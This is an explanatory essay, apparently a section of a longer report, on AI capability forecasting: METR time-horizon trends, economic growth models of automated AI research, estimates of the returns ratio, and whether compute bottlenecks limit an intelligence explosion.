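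The GPT-4 models started at about 4 minutes in 2023, and about three of the 6.5 doublings from there to Claude Opus 4.5 lie within the flat stretch. A modest gain in ability could have produced those three quickly. But the flat stretch can't account for the rapid growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it by then, at an hour.

### From research compute to task length

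The straight line in METR's plot does not explain why horizons grow, or what would happen if the inputs changed. Whitfill and colleagues offer an explanation based on compute. Call the horizon H, physical training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A, as before, and let X be the compute that a developer spends on experiments. They begin with two assumptions:

H = F(CA)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) X^λ

The first specifies only that the horizon is a smooth function F of effective compute. The second, a standard economic model of how research produces ideas, gives how fast efficiency improves. More experiments speed this up, to a degree set by λ. Because the constant β is positive, each percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last.

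Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, which is proportional to X^λ / A^β. If g_A is to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast, so

g_A = (λ/β) g_X

where g_X is the growth rate of experimental compute. The balance corrects itself. If efficiency grows faster than this, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. With compute growing as fast as it has been, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any imbalance disappears within months.

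The growth rate of the horizon is then

g_H = γ (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers devote fixed shares of their total research compute to training and to experiments, both grow at the same rate as the total, g_R, and

g_H = γ (1 + λ/β) g_R

So far, γ could change as models improve. Two "stylised facts", or simplified summaries of the data, help pin it down. The horizon has grown at a constant rate, and so has total research compute. If g_H, g_R and λ/β are all constant, γ must be constant too. The horizon is then a power of effective compute, H ∝ (CA)^γ, and its growth rate stays proportional to that of research compute, so forecasts in which compute growth slows should also have horizon growth slow in proportion.

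The evidence for the first fact is Kwa and colleagues' trend. For the second, the researchers reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using the organisation's tax filings and estimates from Epoch AI. To convert spending into numbers of operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them. On a logarithmic plot, both OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons follow roughly straight lines. This is weak evidence that one caused the other, since many things in AI grew exponentially over those seven years, so the causal claim depends on the assumptions.

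Whitfill and colleagues ran a separate test that held methods fixed, as Ho and colleagues did for their index. They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. Their 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. After each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope relating horizon to compute explained 91% of the remaining variation in horizon.

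The gains shrank somewhat for the largest models, as Llama 3.1's did on the Epoch index. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the bigger models. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%, but a gently flattening curve still fitted slightly better than a straight line. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

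Their slope is about 0.45, so each doubling of the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. A doubling every seven months therefore requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. That agrees well with the researchers' own estimate that physical compute grows about 4-fold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, although their confidence interval for efficiency runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

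The more recent doubling times are much harder to fit. With the same slope, a doubling time of 3.6 months would need effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year, and one of 89 days about 500-fold. These calculations are illustrative, but the results are far above the usual estimates of 10- to 15-fold a year. Either effective compute has grown much faster than those estimates, or the same increase in it now lengthens the horizon more than it used to. The second explanation is plausible because Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are not reasoning models. If it is right, γ has changed, and past growth in compute is a less reliable guide to future horizons than the derivation implies.

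The other weak point is the assumption that only compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues also modelled the contribution of human researchers. With rough figures for OpenAI, whose staff was growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth in this version reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But in both versions, the supply of research labour doesn't depend on what AI can do. They state that their main model excludes a self-reinforcing software loop by assumption, so its forecasts can't count as evidence against one.

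### Could each doubling come sooner than the last?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, argued that horizons might grow superexponentially, and its forecast included this possibility alongside ordinary exponential growth. The main reason was that each doubling may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can carry out a one-day project may lack much of what a one-month project requires, such as planning and keeping track of earlier decisions, but someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-year one. If the same is true of AI, each doubling will come sooner than the last.

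An AI that matched the best people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%. A horizon that grows exponentially is still finite at every date, so anyone who expects such an AI by some date must also expect superexponential growth at some point before then.

In the authors' version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the first takes 4 months. The next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

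4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon is infinite after 40 months. The table compares this with a steady doubling time of 4 months, starting from a two-hour horizon and counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 hours | 20 months | 16.4 months |
| 10 | about 1 working year | 40 months | 26.1 months |
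| 20 | about 1,000 working years | 80 months | 35.1 months |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | 40 months |

The difference is modest at first and then enormous. The end date also depends heavily on the 10% reduction in doubling time, which nobody has measured. The end date is 80 months away if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, but less than 27 months away if each takes 15% less.

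In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal wrote that the arguments for superexponential growth were thin and did not support this particular formula. The curve also reaches infinity at a fixed date almost regardless of what AI can do today. In the example above, a model that starts with a horizon of two seconds instead of two hours still has an infinite horizon after 40 months, which is odd for a forecast supposedly based on current abilities.

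The critique also found that the curve matched METR's historical data poorly. Combining a faster recent pace with doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before implies slower past progress than METR observed. In the example, if the doubling after o3 took 4 months, the one before it would have taken 4.4 months and the one before that 4.9. The increase from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes would then have taken about eight years, but it took just over six.

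Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, replied that some of the criticisms were right and revised the model. But he still thought superexponential growth fairly likely, mainly because horizons must become infinite once AI can match people at tasks of any length. That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when doubling times start to shrink or how quickly. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reach months or years, and only then become superexponential. The poor match with past data counts against a curve whose doubling times have shrunk by a constant 10% since 2019, but not against one whose doubling times start to shrink later.

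The skills argument is easier to test, because it depends on what long tasks involve. Part of METR's November update looked at work that relies on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If projects that last months consist largely of such judgments, they require skills that current models lack, and the later doublings may be no easier than the earlier ones.

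Early results fell short of the *AI 2027* curve. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and a commenter answered that the scenario's superexponential line reached four hours by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the time of Cotra's January forecast, had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, so at the usual ratio its 80% horizon was around an hour. By another measure, progress has since been faster than the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the pace of research at Anthropic is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They rely on METR's estimate of that pace, which does not show the shape of the horizon curve.

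METR's measurements are also too coarse to show yet whether doubling times are shrinking or steady. After 16 months, the illustrative curve with shrinking doubling times is only about 1.8 times as high as the steady exponential, while the interval for Claude Mythos Preview spans a factor of more than six. Telling the two curves apart would take either several more years of data or many more long tasks that people have been timed completing.

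## The case that automated AI research makes growth speed up

The *AI 2027* forecast assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but nobody had measured the 10%. Growth models from economics describe how a feedback loop between AI and AI research could shorten doubling times, and offer a way to calculate by how much. The loop speeds up progress only if it outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

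### Research by people

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, model the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

where R is research effort. Ideally A would include every improvement to AI apart from extra hardware, but most estimates use algorithmic efficiency, so A can keep its earlier meaning. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation, with compute for experiments in place of research effort, and the same balance follows from it. If people do all the research and their effort grows at a steady rate g_R (which now means the growth of research effort, not of research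 compute), the growth rate of software quality settles at

g_A = (λ/β) g_R = r g_R

The returns ratio, r = λ/β, is the strength of returns to research effort divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Software quality, A, now grows exponentially, so the capability index, which rises with ln A, follows a straight line over time. The line is straight for any value of r, and a higher r only makes it steeper, so a straight line in the years when people did the research is no evidence that r is low.

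### Research by AI

Under full automation, research effort comes from AI systems running on the developer's chips. Chan and colleagues give two reasons to treat R as proportional to A when the stock of chips is fixed. If better software makes AI cheaper to run, the same chips can run proportionally more AI researchers. If it makes training more efficient, the same chips can produce a more capable model. The second reason assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

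Replacing R with a multiple of A in the equation for dA/dt, and dividing both sides by A, gives

g_A = c A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1. To get the path over time, differentiate this equation, which gives dg_A/dt = (λ−β) g_A². It follows that 1/g_A changes by the same amount each year:

1/g_A = 1/g₀ − (λ−β) t

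where g₀ is the growth rate at the moment of full automation.

If r is above 1, the right-hand side reaches zero at t = 1/((λ−β)g₀), when the growth rate and ln A both become infinite. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and the index rises linearly. If r is below 1, the growth rate keeps falling and the index grows like the logarithm of time.

The table shows one illustrative case of each. Software quality initially grows by 1.1 e-folds a year, or about threefold. Compute is fixed, β is 1, and each e-fold of A adds 6 index points, as in the earlier example.

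| Index points gained after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.2 (r above 1) | 7 | 17 | 32 | 64 |
| λ = 1.0 (r equal to 1) | 7 | 13 | 20 | 26 |
| λ = 0.7 (r below 1) | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 |

If λ is 1.2, the index becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. If λ is 0.7, the growth rate halves in about 3 years and halves again 6 years later. After one year, the three cases differ by less than two points, which is within the uncertainty of a typical score.

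The table leaves out a possible jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens, or word fragments, a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If AI systems reached expert level and took as much computing power to run as today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

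Such a jump in R would raise the growth rate immediately, whatever the value of r. Suppose it raises the growth rate tenfold when λ is 0.7. The growth rate then takes 2.7 years to fall back to its original level, and in that time software advances as much as it would have in 7 years at the old pace. A returns ratio below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a large burst of progress.

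### How soon the curve would turn upward

Chan and colleagues work through a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is close to Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly saving, and assume no initial jump. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

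In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the same equation reaches infinity after 19 months, two months after that tenfold point at 17 months. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the equation breaks down, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can only run so fast. The 17-month figure also depends on r staying at 1.39 while software becomes about 360 times as efficient, although r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical limits.

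The returns ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, and the difference λ−β determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the usual view that researchers get in each other's way, which would put λ at 1 or less. If λ is 0.7 and r is still 1.39, λ−β halves, and the blow-up comes after about 36 months instead of 19.

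The equation also assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. But a developer has to train a new model before it can do research, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, and shows that growth can't reach infinity unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their equations, in which any fixed delay, however short, prevents growth from reaching infinity.

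With a fixed delay and r above 1, ln A is eventually multiplied by about r in each delay period. If the delay is three months and r is 1.39, ln A eventually grows about 3.7-fold a year. The index then grows exponentially but stays finite at every date, so the case for superlinear growth doesn't depend on a singularity. The delay might also shrink. Eth and Davidson, in their report for the research organisation Forethought, point out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could get steadily shorter.

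Even an observer who saw every improvement arrive would need time to recognise the acceleration. Li and colleagues derive how many improvements the observer must see to tell an accelerating stream of ideas from a steady one. If each improvement makes software 10% better and the other values are those of Chan and colleagues, the observer needs about 29 to be right 95% of the time. Seeing that many would take about 11 months, roughly two-thirds of the way to the blow-up.

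### Estimates of the returns ratio

While people do the research, g_A = r g_R, so dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r. If software quality doubles twice each time effort doubles, r is 2. Chan and colleagues' figures are averages of Epoch AI's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with several published ones, including Erdil and colleagues' 2024 estimate for computer chess and the value that Davidson and Houlden used to simulate a software feedback loop for Forethought.

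| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI, with other efficiency data | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

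Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71, is the widest of its three. The estimates also share some data and methods, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than six independent measurements would be.

Research effort is hard to measure. Epoch AI used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for the number of researchers, but ideas cross between fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique from computer vision. If researchers in neighbouring fields contributed and their numbers grew more slowly than those in the field itself, total effort grew more slowly than the paper count suggests, and r is higher than the estimate. If their numbers grew faster, r is lower.

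A second problem probably makes the estimates too high. Compute grew very quickly over the same period, so some of the gains credited to research may have depended on bigger computers. Davidson suggests that each new scale of hardware gave researchers new easy discoveries, because nobody had yet looked for algorithms that work only at that scale. Those discoveries would run out if the stock of chips stayed fixed. He lowered his estimate of r for this reason, and because a shortage of compute for the most important experiments may limit progress.

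Other omissions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most of the estimates cover pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but leave out later training and better scaffolds. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which undervalues it if no number of ordinary researchers can do what an excellent one does. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so r could quite plausibly be above or below 1.

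### Acceleration before full automation

AI already does part of the research, and the resulting feedback can be measured before research is fully automated. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a 1% rise in A changes the rate of improvement, dA/dt, when human labour and training compute stay fixed. They add a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is that earlier discoveries make later ones harder or easier to find. The indirect effect is that better algorithms produce a more capable model, which speeds up research. Growth accelerates even without more human labour or training compute if the two effects together raise dA/dt by more than 1%.

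In the equation Chan and colleagues use, the direct effect is 1 − β and the indirect effect under full automation is λ. The condition is then 1 − β + λ > 1, which again means r is above 1. While automation is partial, the indirect effect is smaller than λ.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration can sustain itself only if a one-point gain in ECI makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents launched. They conclude that the feedback has been getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

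A calculation shows where such a threshold comes from. If each e-fold of A adds b points, gaining one point through better algorithms takes 1/b e-folds. This makes further ideas harder to find, so ln R has to rise by 1/(rb) to compensate. If b is 5 and r is 1.39, research effort R has to rise by about 15% for each point gained.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still make the index's straight line considerably steeper. For illustration, if human effort keeps growing and each point makes research 9% more productive, below the threshold of 15%, the same equations imply that algorithmic efficiency eventually grows about 2.6 times as fast as it would without feedback.

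The 9% figure deserves little confidence. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link in the loop is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also describes past models, so if the effect per point is rising, later models could cross the threshold even if earlier ones did not.

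### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the equation behind the returns ratio, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

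Research needs all its tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output at most about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

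Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress, each with its own returns ratio above 1. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that people must do hold back everything else. If it only learns to do more tasks, the developer has to spread the same amount of AI labour across more of them while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI grows at 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, and that research staff at frontier companies grow at 0.86 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.07, a ratio of the same form as the earlier estimates of r.

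Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon instead, and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The automated share is then the share of research hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

To estimate how that share grows, Tadepalli looked at 96 of METR's tasks with measured human completion times. Beyond four hours, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31), so each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that remains. If people still did 50% of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and a second to 8%, and further doublings would keep shrinking it without bringing it to zero.

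Tadepalli takes the 131-day doubling time from Time Horizon 1.1 and, following Whitfill and colleagues, attributes 46% of horizon growth to software. This gives a capability ratio of 3.45, well above 1. But only 15 tasks were longer than four hours, and METR designed its tasks to test AI, not to represent a researcher's working week. A fit that starts at one hour instead of four gives an exponent of 0.52, so each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work. The capability ratio is then about 1.4, still above 1.

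To see how much the uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. In another 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. Tadepalli warns that the 49% reflects the chosen ranges and noisy historical data, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

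In this model, efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. It had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth rate explained 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurred, while uncertainty about the horizon's growth rate explained almost none. Whether horizons double every 131 days or every 89 therefore matters much less than how quickly AI gets cheaper to run.

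That rate is poorly known. Tadepalli combines four estimates, three of which lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth is just 0.09, because it includes only improvements that help equally at every scale of compute. Dropping that estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others raises the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to about 1.26.

The model also omits two things that could change the result in opposite directions. It leaves out the compute used in experiments, which could slow research. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a cheaper way to do that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgment.

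### The AI Futures Model and its surprise

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how automation feeds back into AI progress and predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. In the model, AI automates coding first, then research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. AI reaches the first milestone, Automated Coder, when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

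The first version extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged serious weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether horizons grow superexponentially with effective compute, and their answers lead to very different forecast dates.

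By August 2026 they preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles, so an increase from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling. This avoids choosing a horizon, but it requires knowing how much AI helps engineers, which is also difficult to measure.

The December 2025 version predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the project's earlier *AI 2027* models, largely because it predicted less speed-up before that point. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded that this had been far too cautious. They inferred from METR's estimates for Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo,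 who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress takes much more than a 1.7-fold labour uplift. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, as in the first worked example. Compute growth stays the same, so the growth rate of efficiency has to rise about 2.6-fold. If λ is 0.7, that requires nearly four times as much research effort.

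The team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The team used several methods to estimate when it will arrive. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

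| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model, assuming a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
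| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

At least three of these methods don't include further speed-up from automation. A reader could therefore doubt the feedback loop and still reach a date in 2027 or 2028 by assuming the recent faster pace continues. But several methods rely on recent data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would move many of the dates together.

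The February date is the least secure. To get it, the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. This is reasonable if the model is sound, but the speed-up was so unlikely under this one that the remaining simulations may have unusual settings that compensate for a mistake elsewhere. The median moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because that implied slower growth in the months between. They looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

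### One path through the takeoff

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example of how such growth could look after an Automated Coder exists. Its capability scale runs from 0 at that milestone to 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Moving from 0 to 1 takes 18 months in this example, a figure from one of the AI Futures Project's worked examples.

Two things speed up progress along the way. Research compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so compute growth alone doubles the pace once a year. Gan also assumes that the most capable AI makes research ten times as fast as the Automated Coder does with the same compute. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and about 3 more to cover the rest.

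Gan's equations can be rerun with either source of acceleration removed, adjusting the starting speed so that the whole range still takes 18 months.

| Months to reach | A quarter of the range | Half | Three-quarters | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source of acceleration | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Growing compute only | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 18 |
| Feedback from AI only | 8.8 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18 |
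| Both | 11.0 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 18 |

Feedback delays the halfway point more than compute does, but its strength is an assumption. If AI sped up research threefold instead of tenfold, the path would lie between the second and fourth rows, and progress in the final months would be less abrupt.

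## The case that growth stays steady or slows

The equations behind the feedback loop treat research effort as labour alone, so a thousand times as many AI researchers means a thousand times as much research effort. But AI research is largely experimental, and testing a new training method requires chips to train a model with it. If chips are scarce, adding researchers may just lengthen the wait to run experiments.

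### A ceiling on what extra researchers can add

Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one for research effort, R:

R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, enough of one input makes up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, research needs both, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

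Suppose that K, L and R all equal 1 today, that the weights are equal and that σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and with compute fixed the formula simplifies to

R = 2L/(1 + L)

The table shows research effort with equal weights and fixed compute. At σ = 0.5, ten times as much labour raises research effort only 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour can more than double it. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is γ^(1/ρ), which rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

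| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that labour has about two-thirds of the weight at OpenAI. With the remaining third on compute, the ceiling rises from 2 to 3 if σ is 0.5, and from 32 to 243 if σ is 0.83.

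On a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers can increase research effort only up to a limit. Once they reach it, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

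If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but the returns ratio r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1, where γ is the weight on compute. That threshold is 2 if γ is one half and 1.5 if γ is one third. Published central estimates of r range from 0.83 to 1.89. Only the highest exceeds 1.5, and none exceeds 2. The comparison is rough because some of those estimates already account for scarce compute, but it shows that the loop can fail without a hard ceiling.

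In practice, developers keep buying chips. If σ is below 1 and AI labour is abundant, research effort grows in proportion to compute, and the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at r times that of compute. The capability index then rises in a straight line, however many AI researchers there are. This is a strong reason to expect steady growth even if AI becomes excellent at research.

Steady growth could still be faster than today's. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. If research needs both, the shortage of people slows it more each year, and AI labour would end that shortage. Growth in the index would speed up for a while and then become steady again.

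### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. They assume each company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and researchers for the research it wants to do. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, and the company then uses four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2. If the mix hardly changes, σ is close to 0.

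The estimates use 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Using raw compute gives an estimated σ of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute and there is no ceiling. A second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning how many training runs of the largest current size a company's research compute could cover. This gives an estimated σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

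The results differ because computing operations became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. If, for example, the price of an operation halved relative to wages while the largest training runs grew eightfold, a full-size experiment would cost four times as much. Over the period, the companies put a growing share of their research budgets into compute. When compute is measured in operations, they were shifting money towards an input that had become cheaper, as buyers do when they can substitute it for another. But they were also spending more on full-size experiments even though these had become more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without something.

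Both versions have serious problems. If the raw-compute version were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left the estimate of σ unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The experiments version depends on research compute, which companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, so the number of near-frontier experiments is constant in their data. They acknowledge that this version's estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed over the decade.

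The ratio is also doubtful. In one check, Whitfill and colleagues later assumed that training takes a tenth of the compute OpenAI uses for research and training. Experiments would then use nine times as much compute as training, not a third as much.

When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate of σ fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. Even that value would put the ceiling above 300-fold with equal weights. The experiments version gave values near or below zero in every check. The disagreement therefore depends more on whether researchers need experiments that grow with the frontier than on the exact value of σ.

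### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that they won't. Researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones. If their algorithms become twice as efficient, they can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

A sceptic can answer that better algorithms also raise the frontier, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that this number has fallen considerably over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the research workforce also grew and could have made up for some of the shortage.

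Abundant AI labour could also make better use of each experiment by generating better ideas, designing tests more carefully and stopping unpromising runs early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a company where everyone is as good as the median employee with one where everyone is as good as the best. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast at the second company.

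Estimates of σ from the wider economy don't capture such gains, because they count workers without measuring their quality. They also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could raise it by many orders of magnitude. One estimate for US manufacturing, about 0.7, implies a ceiling of five- or sixfold. Davidson thinks any ceiling below tenfold is implausible for AI research, because there are so many ways to save compute.

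He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ of 0.83 to 1. Across that range, a hundredfold increase in labour raises effort 6- to 10-fold, so the bottleneck would do little to stop an early acceleration. It would matter much more after a millionfold increase in labour, which raises effort 24- to 1,000-fold.

Davidson gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow 100,000-fold within a year without extra hardware. This is a demanding definition of an explosion, since at the illustrative 6 points per e-fold, such growth would add 69 index points, or about five years of progress at the recent pace.

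How much compute limits research progress depends largely on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. This supports the case for a compute bottleneck, though small models might still show early signs of those improvements. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolations from very small scales already work, and they call the evidence on compute mixed. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. For example, a company could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress.

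### Slower growth in compute

If compute sets the pace of research, a slowdown in compute would slow both parts of effective compute. Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

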